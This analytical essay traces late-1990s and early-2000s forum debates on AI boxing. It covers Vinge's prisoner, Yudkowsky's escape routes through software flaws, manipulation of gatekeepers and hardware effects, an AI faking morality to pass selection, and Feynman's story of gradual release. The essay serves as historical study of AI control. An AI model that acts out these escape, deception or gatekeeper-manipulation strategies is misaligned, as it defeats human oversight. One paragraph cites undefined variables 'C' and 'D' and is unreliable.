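# The early forum argument that no human could keep a superintelligence locked up

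## The proposal to lock up an AI, and the reply in outline

AI boxing means keeping an artificial intelligence on isolated hardware, with few and closely watched channels to the outside, so that it cannot do harm even if its goals are bad. The isolated machine is the box, and the gatekeeper is the person who talks to the AI and can release it. From the late 1990s, contributors to a small group of internet forums argued about whether a box could hold a superintelligence (SI), a mind far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The standard reply was that it could not, because a superintelligence would persuade its gatekeepers to release it, find a leak that the builders had missed, or escape through the answers that people asked it for.

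LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on one of those forums, divides the problem into keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing people to let it out. But the forum reply contains more than two claims, and they depend to different degrees on the AI being more capable than its jailers.

### The four forums

The Extropians list was an email list for people who hoped that technology would carry humans past their biological limits. Robin Hanson, an economist, organised one of its better-known debates. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts that he invited 34 people to comment on the forecasts of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The discussion then continued on the list, where anyone could join, from 6 to 20 September 1998. The 15 posts selected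 in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include two by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known critic of boxing AIs. That December, the list directly discussed how to contain an AI.

SL4 was a second mailing list on which Yudkowsky was a leading voice. Its members argued about an "AI jail" in June 2001. Five years later, Hibbard (2006) used the list to dispute Yudkowsky's views on machine learning and copied his message to the Extropians' chat list, whose readership plainly overlapped with SL4's.

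Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. In 2008 Yudkowsky published two essays there that are relevant to boxing, "That Alien Message" in May and "Dreams of Friendliness" in August. That year he and Hanson also debated how quickly an AI might pull ahead of everyone else, and the debate later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The community site LessWrong now hosts Yudkowsky's essays from the blog, along with many later posts on boxing. Yudkowsky wrote there in 2009, the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano did so in 2010, and new proposals for confinement were still appearing in November 2025.

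### What the proposals asked for

On the web page for his 2002 AI-box games, Yudkowsky has an imaginary questioner make the usual proposal to keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to the original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe.

Sealing the hardware removes the AI's direct routes to the world, such as a network connection or a robot arm. The single channel, which the forum writers usually pictured as a text terminal, lets the programmers question the AI and use what it tells them, while keeping the traffic low enough for a person to read all of it. The last part of the proposal makes the box a quarantine, because somebody must eventually decide whether to release the AI based on what it says and does inside. The AI can therefore try to influence that decision.

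Atkins (1998), writing to the Extropians list, imagined a corporation that builds a "slave" superintelligence to defeat its business rivals. The company would house it in a physically secure room, cut off from the internet and all other computers, with very strict procedures for the staff who dealt with it. Atkins thought this should contain it, barring "wild physics discoveries". The corporation would keep the AI permanently as a tool, close to what later writers called an oracle AI, which only answers questions.

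James Rogers, whose message Fabulich (2000) quoted on the same list, wanted to put hard limits on the AI's resources until people had the technologies to deal with a failure. He argued that an AI running below its potential would still be extraordinarily useful, and could help pay for moving people off the planet before anyone released an unconstrained one.

Hanson suggested something closer to a breeding programme. In the passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted to attack the idea, Hanson would create many different AIs, watch how they treated one another in contained environments, repeatedly select the ones whose behaviour people judged moral, and release them once their behaviour looked stable. Yudkowsky (2002) also mentions people who would seal an entire laboratory, and others who would train the AI with exposure to the outside and only then shut it in. He considered all such refinements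 moot if humans could not keep the AI in at all.

### Vinge's prisoner

The best-known early case against confinement predates these exchanges. Vinge (1993) made it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that such minds would then build still better ones ever more quickly. He called the resulting break in history the Singularity. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but argued that people could bind them with rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

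He argues against physical confinement with a thought experiment. Suppose you were locked in your house, with only limited data access to your masters outside, who thought a million times more slowly than you. Over years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

At this ratio, one second for the masters is a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, for the prisoner. A master who takes a minute to read a message and type an answer gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next one. The prisoner can scheme for five years in a little over two and a half minutes of the masters' time, and an hour's meeting of the masters lasts about 114 years for the prisoner.

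Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than a human but is no cleverer. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and considered it the lesser case. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. The thought experiment therefore involves less than a full superintelligence. Vinge does not describe the prisoner's advice or explain how it would lead to escape, so the reader has to accept that enough thinking time would produce such advice. The escape also works only if the masters act on it.

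Vinge used an economic argument against confinement by rules. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machine.

### Friendly AI

By 2001 Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (a non-profit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had an alternative programme that he called Friendly AI. It aimed to make an AI safe by giving it goals that led it to want to benefit people, rather than by restraining an AI that wanted something else. The idea had roots in the Extropians discussions of December 1998. Bostrom (1998) had argued there for building a moral system into a superintelligence, which would be able to work out how its makers meant that system to apply. Billy Brown, another contributor, had written that no group of humans could impose durable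 artificial constraints on a self-modifying system of such complexity, and Yudkowsky had answered "Hallelujah".

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) turned this conviction into a design principle. Designers should make the "conservative" assumption that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, just as a bridge engineer assumes far heavier traffic than anyone expects. To those who accepted this, boxing looked like a distraction. Yudkowsky argued that layers of safeguards deal with problems that arise only long after the AI has begun to go wrong, and wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Restraints that run against the AI's goals also multiply, because each inhibition needs further inhibitions to protect it, until the programmers come to fear every increase in the AI's ability. Yudkowsky named this condition the Adversarial Swamp. He still recommended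 some safeguards, such as a counter that would stop a primitive self-improving program and alert its programmers if it made fifty times its usual daily number of improvements. But he held that, past a certain point, a safeguard works only if the AI itself sees the reason for it.

Yudkowsky discussed boxes only briefly in the document. He wrote that an unfriendly transhuman AI "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. "Transhuman AI" was the lists' term for any AI above human level, whether slightly or vastly. He asked the reader to accept the claim for the moment as a matter of Singularity theory, and did not argue for it there. Much also depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is fast if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes years. Yudkowsky treated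 a fast takeoff as the conservative assumption for a designer, and also thought it the most likely.

### The six claims

Pulled apart, the reply to boxing consists of six claims. The names are labels of convenience, since the forum writers seldom separated them.

- The persuasion claim: a good enough mind can get a human gatekeeper to release it, however determined the gatekeeper is. It may not even need to win over everyone, since, as Fabulich (1998) pointed out, convincing a few of its keepers would do.
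- The side-channel claim: no box built by humans is free of leaks that a good enough mind could use. A side channel is any route for information or influence that the designers did not intend, such as a software flaw or a physical effect of the hardware.
- The output claim: anything the AI says that people act on is a way for it to affect the world. The "helpful advice" of Vinge's prisoner is an example, and the AI need never leave the box to give it.
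- The demand claim: people will release a useful boxed AI because they want more of what it gives. The pressure comes from customers, owners or governments, and the AI need not ask for anything.
- The gap claim: the AI that matters will be far above its jailers, and will get there before they can learn from weaker ones. When Yudkowsky dismissed Hanson's contained environments, he wrote that the subject was "Vingean Powers", after Vinge's word for superintelligences beyond human understanding, and that any AI which people could safely contain was not one to worry about.
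- The one-failure claim: a single escape is enough to lose everything, so a box must never fail. Yudkowsky (1998) asked whether any sane person would "bet the planet" on everything going right.

Persuasion, side channels, outputs and demand are four ways for a boxed AI to reach the world, and the jailers have to close them all because the AI needs only one. Suppose, for illustration, that the jailers have a 90 per cent chance of closing each route and that the routes fail independently. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the box fails about one time in three. If the figure for each route rises to 99 per cent, a single box holds about 96 per cent of the time, but the chance that ten laboratories' boxes all hold is only about 67 per cent. Under the one-failure claim, that leaves about a one-in-three chance of losing everything, though a similar failure rate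 might be tolerable in the first generation of most other equipment.

The AI's owners cannot solve the problem by blocking all its output either. A silent AI could not persuade anyone or give dangerous advice, but Fabulich observed that its owners would then have "a giant space heater" and might as well switch it off. Any answer they let through to make the AI useful could itself be dangerous, and good answers strengthen the demand for more. A defender of boxing therefore has to find a way for the AI to communicate enough to be useful while remaining safe.

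The persuasion and side-channel claims both concern a "good enough" mind, and the gap claim is that the mind in the box will be good enough. If the gap claim is right, the jailers also lose the usual remedy for a faulty prison, which is to study the escapes of less capable inmates and repair the walls. If they never get to practise on weaker AIs, and the first escape leaves no chance to try again, they have to build a box that works the first time against an opponent unlike any they have met.

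## The Extropians exchange of 1998 and 1999

On 9 December 1998, members of the Extropians list began a debate about containing an AI and went through the main arguments in about six hours. The debate grew out of a dispute earlier that week between Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, and Yudkowsky over whether programmers should give a superintelligence any particular values. John Clark, another member of the list, thought that hard-wired restraints would only make an AI more likely to go insane, and that "you can't outsmart somebody vastly more intelligent than you are". Bostrom quoted him and agreed that coercion was the wrong tool. He wanted to choose the AI's values so that it would not want to hurt people, just as a society where nobody wants to commit crimes needs no police.

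Brown (1998) replied that this might work for a fixed program but not for the kind they were discussing. Programmers did not know how to build a transhuman AI and could only make something that might evolve into one. He expected such a seed AI, a program that rewrites its own code to become more capable, to be at least several hundred thousand lines long. A fixed morality module would eventually break, and an adaptable one would mutate unpredictably. The best anyone could do was teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope that those rules required it to be nice.

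Brown had already suggested building something weaker. His machine would pursue one goal and stop once it reached it, would lack full self-awareness, and could not recode itself while running. Yudkowsky (1998) doubted that a program with these limits could still be useful. His example was EURISKO, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best. He expected it to "collapse in a heap" without its self-monitoring. If he was right, nobody could make confinement easier by building an AI too simple to plot an escape but still clever enough to be useful.

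### Hanson's contained environments

Hanson (1998) answered Brown that "we could do a little more", and proposed his scheme of repeatedly selecting moral AIs in contained environments and then releasing them. He warned that evolutionary pressure would act on the AIs again after their release, a reservation his critics passed over. In his view, the only real reason for confidence would be to expect that the outside world rewarded moral behaviour because most other creatures in it also behaved morally. Long-term safety under his plan therefore depended on conditions outside the box.

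Brown was the first to object, about an hour later. Brown (1998) wrote that even a mildly transhuman AI would work out what was going on and fool its observers about its morality, and that a Power would get round any security through code or social engineering (deceiving the people who run the system). If a mild transhuman can fake good behaviour, Hanson's repeated selection does harm, because each round keeps the most convincing performers whatever their real aims. Brown's objection assumes an AI that understands it is under test and has something to hide. It doesn't assume that the AI is much cleverer than its observers, and it doesn't depend on how secure the box is, since the deceived observers would let the AI out themselves.

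Eighteen minutes after Brown's answer, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a more sweeping one, writing that anything people could safely contain was not an AI they needed to worry about. He said the subject was Powers and "Culture Minds", the vastly superior machine intelligences of Iain M. Banks's novels, and "not your mail filter". He argued that trying Hanson's scheme on superintelligences would guarantee that at least one went mad, broke out and "stomped on the planet". He thought the scheme multiplied the risk by a hundred for no benefit, and said he would rather rely on three million lines of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, written in the old business programming language COBOL.

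The arithmetic behind this is sound if the AIs escape independently. If each of a hundred AIs has a 1 per cent chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But AIs in identical boxes would share the same weaknesses, so they would tend to escape together or not at all, and the chance of at least one escape would grow more slowly with their number.

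Yudkowsky added that a single mind, however badly its makers had botched it, had "a good chance" of recovering and becoming sane. He was assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind tends to correct its own flaws, which is a separate matter from whether a box could hold it. He relied on this assumption in much of what he wrote on the list in those years.

### The four issues

Atkins then asked whether the list had ever discussed secure containment. Many people seemed to be saying that an AI would break out "no matter what you do", which he found "a little far-fetched". Yudkowsky (1998) gave him four reasons to believe it, which require quite different things of the AI.

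Yudkowsky first argued that even the best software has security holes. His example was the programming language Java, whose maker, Sun, had announced a security flaw in it. Java lets a computer run a stranger's program inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keeps the program away from the rest of the machine. Yudkowsky exaggerated somewhat in calling it a language designed for "nothing BUT security", and said it still wasn't secure enough to bet the planet on. He could not recall whether the flaw would have let an AI out.

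The software issue requires only an AI that is as good at finding bugs as a skilled human hacker, so it arises even without a superintelligence. It also gets the AI less far than the other routes, because a program that breaks out of its sandbox gains control only of the computer it runs on. If that computer is not connected to any other, as in the facility Atkins went on to describe, the AI still needs a person or some physical effect to reach the outside world.

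The second issue was mental manipulation. Yudkowsky observed that the brain devotes "an astonishing amount of complexity" to persuasion. He argued that people evolved to resist particular kinds of attack from other humans, which leaves them vulnerable to an attacker that works differently. A superintelligence "with a full understanding of that system" could quite likely "dangle us on puppet strings". It would need only one human to make an opening, which it could then widen by other methods. As evidence that people are open to bad ideas, he cited the list's own recent debate.

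Here the AI has to be far more capable, with a complete working model of human psychology built from whatever information its makers have given it and from its conversations with them. The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that people have exploitable weaknesses but gives no idea of how serious they are. Con artists already exploit some of them, but they can look for easy victims, while a boxed AI has to persuade whoever is at the terminal. Nobody could test the claim in 1998, and experiments with persuasive AI systems came only decades later.

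Clark posted a more modest version of the argument to the list in August 1999. He recalled that people who were nowhere near being geniuses had talked him into doing stupid things, and concluded that a hyper-intelligent AI would have little trouble getting him to turn off all the safety switches. This version doesn't require a complete theory of the mind, only the premise that a better persuader succeeds more often, and Clark's candour about himself makes it hard to dismiss. But Clark was presumably not on his guard when he did those stupid things, whereas a gatekeeper knows that the AI may be trying to manipulate him.

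Yudkowsky's third issue was physical manipulation, which could defeat even perfectly designed software. Code-breakers had already attacked hardened chips by using radiation to flip individual bits and exploiting the resulting arithmetic errors. Even if such a chip works flawlessly in normal conditions, a wrong result computed with a secret key can reveal part of the key.

In those attacks, however, the attacker is outside the chip and has a radiation source, whereas a boxed AI would have to produce a useful physical effect from inside, through its own computations. Yudkowsky conjectured that although low-level physics looks chaotic to humans, a high enough intelligence might perceive "strange attractors", the patterns into which a chaotic system settles, and combine them to get useful results. Of the three ways out, this one would require the most of the AI, which would have to learn more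 about the behaviour of its own hardware than its builders knew, with little chance to experiment. Later that afternoon Atkins ruled out this possibility by excluding wild discoveries in physics from his question.

The fourth issue was that security would slow the AI down, even if the box never leaked. Yudkowsky estimated that Java ran ten times slower than C++. To make the software reasonably secure against a superintelligence, its owners might have to run it through several layers of interpretation on simulated hardware, at a thousandth of its normal speed. He thought this slowdown would probably ensure that "less scrupulous groups" had an AI ten years earlier.

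His figure follows from the growth of computing power. If computing power per dollar doubles every T years, slowing the project by a factor of S delays it by T × log₂ S years. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so a delay of ten years implies one doubling a year. At one doubling every eighteen months, the delay would be fifteen years. Yudkowsky thought that a ban on networked computing would slow the project by a further factor of thousands or millions, which at his rate adds ten to twenty years or more. He joked that perhaps he shouldn't worry, since running hundreds of superintelligences in a sandbox on one computer would not be feasible until about 2070.

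This argument makes three assumptions about the builders and none about the AI's cleverness or intentions: the careful group has rivals close behind it, computing power decides who finishes first, and good security is very expensive. The last assumption matters a great deal, because a box that only doubled the cost of running the AI would set its owners back one year at Yudkowsky's rate. Clemmensen (1998) reached a similar conclusion six days later without any figures. He pointed out that a scheme relying on stopping AIs from reprogramming themselves works only if every researcher follows it. Most would be tempted not to, and a single one who gave in would defeat it.

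After setting out the four issues, Yudkowsky conceded that "no matter what you do" might be extreme, and that there might be a 5 per cent chance of nothing going wrong. He asked whether anyone was "that desperate". The number was rhetorical, but a person could agree with it while thinking each escape route only moderately likely. If the software, the staff and the hardware each had an independent 37 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold only about 5 per cent of the time.

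### Atkins's vault

Ten minutes after Yudkowsky's message, Fabulich (1998) suggested that a superintelligence might escape without hacking through any defences. It would work out that it was in a box and that people could let it out, and then it would only have to persuade some of them to do so.

The assumption that a superintelligence would work this out is less obvious than it looks, and Moss (1998) had denied it on the list that summer. *Who's Afraid of the SI?* imagined a superintelligence that grew from a sociable program on a home computer. Its universe would consist of voices, faces and gestures, and it could no more leave that universe than humans can leave theirs. People could put information in and take it out, but the AI would regard them as something like laws of physics. It might invent products and write epic poetry far better than humans could without ever knowing that humans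 existed. Moss considered this the most likely outcome of research at the time, and thought that building a dangerous AI would take years of careful planning or extraordinary bad luck.

Moss's picture is hard to maintain for an AI that does useful work. To invent a usable product, the AI needs to know what people are like and what they want, and a mind that can write an epic has presumably learned a good deal about human motives. Brown, in turn, noted in the list of six problems he posted half an hour after Fabulich that people must have contact with the AIs to get any idea of what they are like.

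Three of Brown's problems concerned software. Nobody had ever securely contained even programs written by humans, containment would be harder with the faster machines and more complex programs that a superintelligence needed, and the AI would be a better programmer than its jailers. The other problems concerned people. The AI could bribe someone, or give away valuable programs that contained seeds of itself. It could argue in court that it was a person and that its owners were keeping it as a slave. Brown thought this was exactly the case and that the AI would probably win. It could also talk to reporters and campaign on behalf of the "poor, helpless, exploited" AI. The legal and press routes need only a sympathetic public, so an AI of ordinary human ability could use them.

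Brown's main worry was what something with an IQ of 1,000 could come up with, given that he had thought of this list in 15 minutes. The list is good evidence that nobody can be sure of having closed every escape route. It is weaker evidence that a box would fail, because the people guarding the AI can also read the list, refuse the gifts and keep the reporters out.

Atkins's secure corporate facility had no networks and put its staff under strict procedures, so the AI could try to influence only a small number of trained people. Brown asked in reply what the company meant to do with the AI. Would it write programs that no human could understand, to run on computers outside the vault, design machines that were just as hard to understand, or give political and economic advice for people to follow? Brown thought the company "might be able to get something useful" from an AI that was merely transhuman,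 but that anything a superintelligence produced would be a trap that could free it, destroy humanity, or both.

This is consistent with Brown's earlier message, in which even a mild transhuman would deceive its observers, because Hanson's purpose differed from Atkins's. Hanson's observers had to judge an AI's character well enough to release it, and a good liar would fool them. The company in Atkins's example had no plan to release its AI and needed only to judge its products. It could use them without trusting the AI if its staff understood them well enough to check them. Brown's examples suggest that the danger begins when the staff can no longer do this, so the limit of safe use depends on the kind of work as well as on the AI's intelligence.

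### Smaller powers

Hanson returned to Yudkowsky's objection the next day. "Superpowers will evolve from smaller powers," Hanson wrote, so while only smaller powers were possible, people might try to make them moral and hope that the powers descended from them would inherit some of that morality. He added that lines of law code had the same limitation, because programmers could install them only in smaller powers and would have to hope that the larger powers these became would not want to remove them.

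The second point applies well beyond COBOL. Anyone who plans to make a superintelligence safe through its goals has to set those goals while the AI is still weak enough for people to modify. Hanson's remark therefore applies to Bostrom's proposal and to Yudkowsky's later Friendly AI. Both depend on a period when the AI is less powerful, and on something from that period lasting as the AI grows more powerful.

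Taken alone, Yudkowsky's answer defined the containable cases away. If an AI counts as worrying only when no box can hold it, then it is true that no box can hold a worrying AI, however good boxes are. To say something about real boxes, Yudkowsky needs the further premise that even the most capable AI a well-built box can hold would be unable to cause a catastrophe if it escaped. If that premise is false, some AIs are both dangerous and containable, and a box is well worth having for them.

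Hanson's reply stands even if C is lower than D, because he wanted to work on the ancestors of the dangerous AIs. It fails if moral behaviour does not survive the growth from a small power to a large one, which was Brown's complaint about mutating code. It also fails if the growth is too fast for people to have time with the smaller powers. Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends heavily on his position on speed.

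Three months earlier, in *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) had predicted a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards". A seed AI would stall until it understood its own architecture, and could then redesign itself and rapidly pass the human level. The first crude version might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it used that power as efficiently as a brain does, its old intelligence would take up only 1 per cent of the machine, leaving the rest for further growth.

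In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted, Jeff Davis argued in August 1999 that a self-improving AI on limited hardware must reach a limit, because the minimum hardware its first version needs is also the maximum its later versions can use. Its improvement could therefore be substantial but not unbounded. On Yudkowsky's figures, though, the spare capacity inside the box would already amount to a hundredfold gain without any extra hardware.

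The same message of September 1998 describes a second possibility, which favours Hanson. If human programmers were more efficient than the processes that shape the brain, the seed AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's power, and perhaps have nothing left to gain. It could then stay at about the human level through two or three doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky thought this period could last ten years at most. People would have spent it with the kind of AI that he dismissed in December as not worth worrying about.

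Hanson doubted that AI would become superintelligent so suddenly. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) argued that if a handful of big insights had produced most of the progress in AI, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was far from true, so he thought progress probably depended on many small insights that take years to accumulate. He also argued that history showed sharp changes in rates of growth but not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years, for example. He found little support in this history for "AI gods in a few weeks". Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at greater length in 2008.

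On 14 December 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that the period of intelligence before the present one had lasted three million years, that the present one had lasted about fifty thousand, and that the next "will last a few weeks at the most". The present period is one-sixtieth as long as the previous one, and another reduction by the same factor gives about 830 years, not a few weeks. A period of three weeks would require a reduction by a factor of nearly 900,000. In the same message he said that he probably had no more predictive ability than a Neanderthal, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast exact enough to rule out a slow takeoff.

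So his answer to Hanson is more than a definition only if we assume the snap, and he had better reasons for thinking the snap possible than for thinking it certain. Brown's answer is easier to defend, because an AI that fakes its morality defeats the selection scheme even at a modest level of ability and at any speed of takeoff. But Brown's answer doesn't apply to AIs too weak to see through the test, and Hanson wanted to start with those.

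### The graded claim of December 1999

A year later the subject came up again, in a thread about what AIs are for. Ken Clements reported that he and others had found a way around every method they had proposed for preventing a runaway AI. His reply to Leitl shows that they had in mind an intelligence that emerged across the routers of a network. Yudkowsky answered with a case that would be easier to contain, an isolated computer running a Java program that could only put text on a screen. He thought this setup was unrealistic, because the first transhuman AI would probably need a supercomputer or a large network of machines.

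He then imagined himself as the gatekeeper, "absolutely determined" not to let the AI out. He thought a contest against a mild transhuman, with sixteen times the processing power of a human and four times his own intelligence, "might be a fair fight", but his answer for a Power was "forget it".

The gap in the first case is tiny compared with the one in the earlier debate. If all the sixteenfold power went into speed, the AI would have sixteen minutes to think while a gatekeeper took one minute to read and reply. Vinge's prisoner ran a million times faster than his masters, so the same minute would have given him nearly two years.

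Yudkowsky also believed that he knew enough cognitive science and philosophy to block an attempt to change his will by direct argument, and to ignore anything that looked like one. If he noticed something peculiar happening in his mind, he would smash the computer before the change was complete. The AI would therefore have to influence him through channels he did not recognise, in steps too small to notice, so that he lost the determination to destroy it before he realised what was happening. He thought the AI could "simply waltz out" if the person guarding it was willing to discuss philosophy.

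The outcome depends on the AI's ability, how well the gatekeeper knows his own mind, and his readiness to destroy a valuable machine on a suspicion. Time also matters. Yudkowsky wrote that if he let the AI talk and did not smash the box, "I'm going to lose eventually". Eventual defeat is compatible with a fair fight if each conversation carries a small risk. At a constant 1 per cent, the AI would have an even chance of success after 69 conversations. The gatekeeper can improve his odds by talking less, but he would also learn less from the AI.

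In this message, Yudkowsky made the full persuasion claim, that no amount of determination helps the gatekeeper, only about Powers. His claim about the mild transhuman was conditional. He also weakened his reply to Hanson, perhaps without meaning to, by allowing that a skilled gatekeeper might hold the sixteenfold AI, at least for a time. He plainly thought that AI was worth worrying about, since he wrote that there was basically nothing he could do to keep it down.

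Ross Finlayson replied about an hour later, asking whether an AI that is n times smarter has an IQ of n times 100 or thinks as fast as n average people. The answer is unclear from Yudkowsky's message, which makes the comparison much less precise. Finlayson proposed monitoring an AI more closely as its power grew and making sure that people could halt its program, though he admitted this would be harder if it ran on many machines. He also wanted access controls on sensitive systems outside the box, so that an AI that argued its way out "into the wild" might still be unable to get into anything that could cause mass destruction.

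This last suggestion is an answer to the one-failure claim because it gives people a second line of defence after an escape. It could work against the mild transhuman, but a Power would, by definition, be as far beyond the builders of the outer defences as beyond the builders of the box.

### Letting the AI out

Yudkowsky ended his message by saying that the contest would not take place. He said that in real life he would release the AI immediately, "because I'm its friend", and he suspected that anyone self-aware enough to resist it would do the same. He wrote that "the correct thing to do is to let the AI out of the box". He thought a person who did not simply smash the machine was probably in a mood to reason and would come to agree.

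In this version, the AI does not need to manipulate the gatekeeper if release is the correct decision and he can see that it is. It may not need to be more intelligent than he is, either. But his openness to argument makes him a poor guard if release is a mistake.

Yudkowsky had given most of the reasons for his confidence a year earlier. Yudkowsky (1998) told Bostrom that programmers should make the AI seek "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers". He feared that a fixed set of values would have unforeseen consequences. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive forever but forbid them even to relieve their boredom. When Bostrom said that people would want to make sure a superintelligence was kind to them, Yudkowsky replied that making sure of it "would be immoral".

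Yudkowsky also believed that time was short. He told Brown that his main reason for building a seed AI was "to beat the nanotechnologists", because he expected self-replicating machines to destroy the world within a few years if nuclear war did not. He asked Brown whether he really trusted humans more than AIs, and said that he might trust himself and two others but would trust an AI over any human. Brown would trust no single being with unlimited power, and preferred a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another. By August 1999 Yudkowsky was writing, "I'm on the AI's side." That December, the day before the graded claim, he said the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than humans and end human history "before it gets ugly".

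Bostrom had pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that recognising what is good differs from wanting to do it. He also offered an argument that did not require Yudkowsky to change his ethics. The universe has so many resources that a superintelligence could protect humans with little sacrifice, as a precaution in case human life turned out to have great moral value after all. Riley asked how anyone would know when such an AI was mistaken. He asked whether Yudkowsky would fight an AI that decided the human race should not exist, or assume that it must be right because it was smarter.

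Yudkowsky made both the four-issue case and the graded claim before he had a Friendly AI programme to promote, and while he still opposed building in kindness to humans, so he was not attacking boxes to make room for that programme. The timing does suggest a different reason for caution, because someone who thinks the AI ought to be released has little incentive to search for a box that works.

By 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had moved much closer to Bostrom's position. He still had a low opinion of boxes. In 1999 he had thought that a gatekeeper who gave in to the AI was making the correct decision, but he now thought that an unfriendly AI with nothing but a text terminal would probably end humanity.

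## The "AI jail" thread on SL4, 2001: release because people want it

In June 2001, members of the SL4 list discussed AI confinement again in a thread called "Effective(?) AI Jail". The Extropians had mostly argued about what a clever AI might do to its guards. In a post on 15 June, an engineer named Carl Feynman worried more about what everyone else might do once the AI had proved useful.

### Eleven rounds and no key

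Feynman was answering Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia that January. In Wales's scenario, the builders have a superintelligence in a box and do not know whether it is Friendly, because Yudkowsky did his best to make it so but may have made a mistake. Wales goes in to talk to it for 30 minutes. He has a gun but no key to the box, and at one point he types a threat to put all eleven rounds through the AI's processor.

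Under this arrangement, the person who talks to the AI can't release it. In the contest Yudkowsky had imagined in December 1999, the same person could do both, so a moment's weakness was enough to lose. Even if the AI wins Wales over completely, the most he can do for it on the spot is not shoot, though he will leave remembering whatever it told him.

Feynman conceded that an AI is easy to keep in a box if you never mean to let it out. But he thought Wales had overlooked that a jail must also release prisoners who deserve it, and he asked when an AI would deserve release. Holding the AI at gunpoint for half an hour doesn't help much to answer that, because an unfriendly AI that understood the threat would be polite to Wales, just as a Friendly one would.

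### The five visitors

In Feynman's story, everyone is very suspicious of a boxed AI. Five people go in to talk to it, one after another. The first comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that reconciles her with her estranged husband. The third has a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture, unsolved since 1859, that bears on the prime numbers. The fourth has spiritual insights and starts a mass movement that brings peace of mind to thousands. The fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks any of them to let it out, and it always seems very nice.

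Then the visitors come back with requests. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to have the AI run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to correspond with it about more theorems. The guru's followers demand personal counselling and will hold a vigil on the owner's lawn until they get it. The pharmacologist wants the AI to have a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and a supply of mentally ill people so it can develop more drugs.

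Most of these people want one more connection to the AI, and each has a decent reason to think theirs will do little harm. A telephone line for marriage counselling gives the AI little more access than the terminal visitors have already used. But an AI with all five connections manages money, talks privately to strangers and experiments on human brains, so it is barely confined, even if nobody ever decided to release it.

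Feynman then asked an owner who still refuses to release the AI to consider who else might agree to do it. He mentioned the board of directors, the government, the mob on the lawn, and a system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape. The administrator is a different kind of problem because an AI is software that people can copy, so he needs only the tape and a buyer, without a vote or a key.

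So the owner lets it loose. Before long the AI controls billions of dollars and has the trust of thousands of people, a worldwide reputation for wisdom and an organised following. It also has a squad of people with heavily rebuilt brains, whom Feynman called "algernons" after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story about surgically raised intelligence. All is well if the AI stays nice, but if it doesn't, "we go straight to hell", and by then nobody can do anything about it. Feynman concluded, as Yudkowsky had in *Creating Friendly AI*, that the builders should make the AI Friendly and not count on a jail.

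Nobody in Feynman's story falls under what he called "spooky mental control". He thought such control was possible, but he knew that some people disagreed and considered his example stronger without it. Leaving it out separates the claim that people would release an AI because they want it from the claim that the AI could persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky's AI-box games of the following year tested whether a gatekeeper would give in to the AI. A gatekeeper whom no argument could move would be little help to the owner in Feynman's story, since the directors could replace him.

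Careful supervision adds to the pressure to release the AI. One terminal that takes a visitor every half hour around the clock can serve 48 people a day, or 17,520 a year. If the AI gives good marriage advice, far more people will want it, and each satisfied visitor makes the queue longer. The owner can shorten the queue only by adding terminals, and past a certain number nobody can read all the conversations.

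People can also give in to the pressure when everyone understands the danger. Suppose the owner believes that release carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. Plenty of people would accept that risk to themselves for five billion dollars, but the owner would also be imposing it on the other six billion people alive in 2001, most of whom would get nothing for it. That is about 60 million expected deaths. Feynman did not make this argument, but it explains how sensible people could press for a release that was bad for the world as a whole, if the one-failure claim is true.

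### Pleading and racing

Eight months earlier, on the Extropians list, Fabulich had made nearly the same argument. He pictured an AI that constantly begged its captors for a little access, supervised if they liked, perhaps only to something as seemingly harmless as a web browser. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping such an AI locked up permanently. He expected the AI to do especially well if its case reached the wider public, which he thought might be easier to manipulate than its keepers. Brown had raised a similar worry in 1998 with his example of reporters and lawyers.

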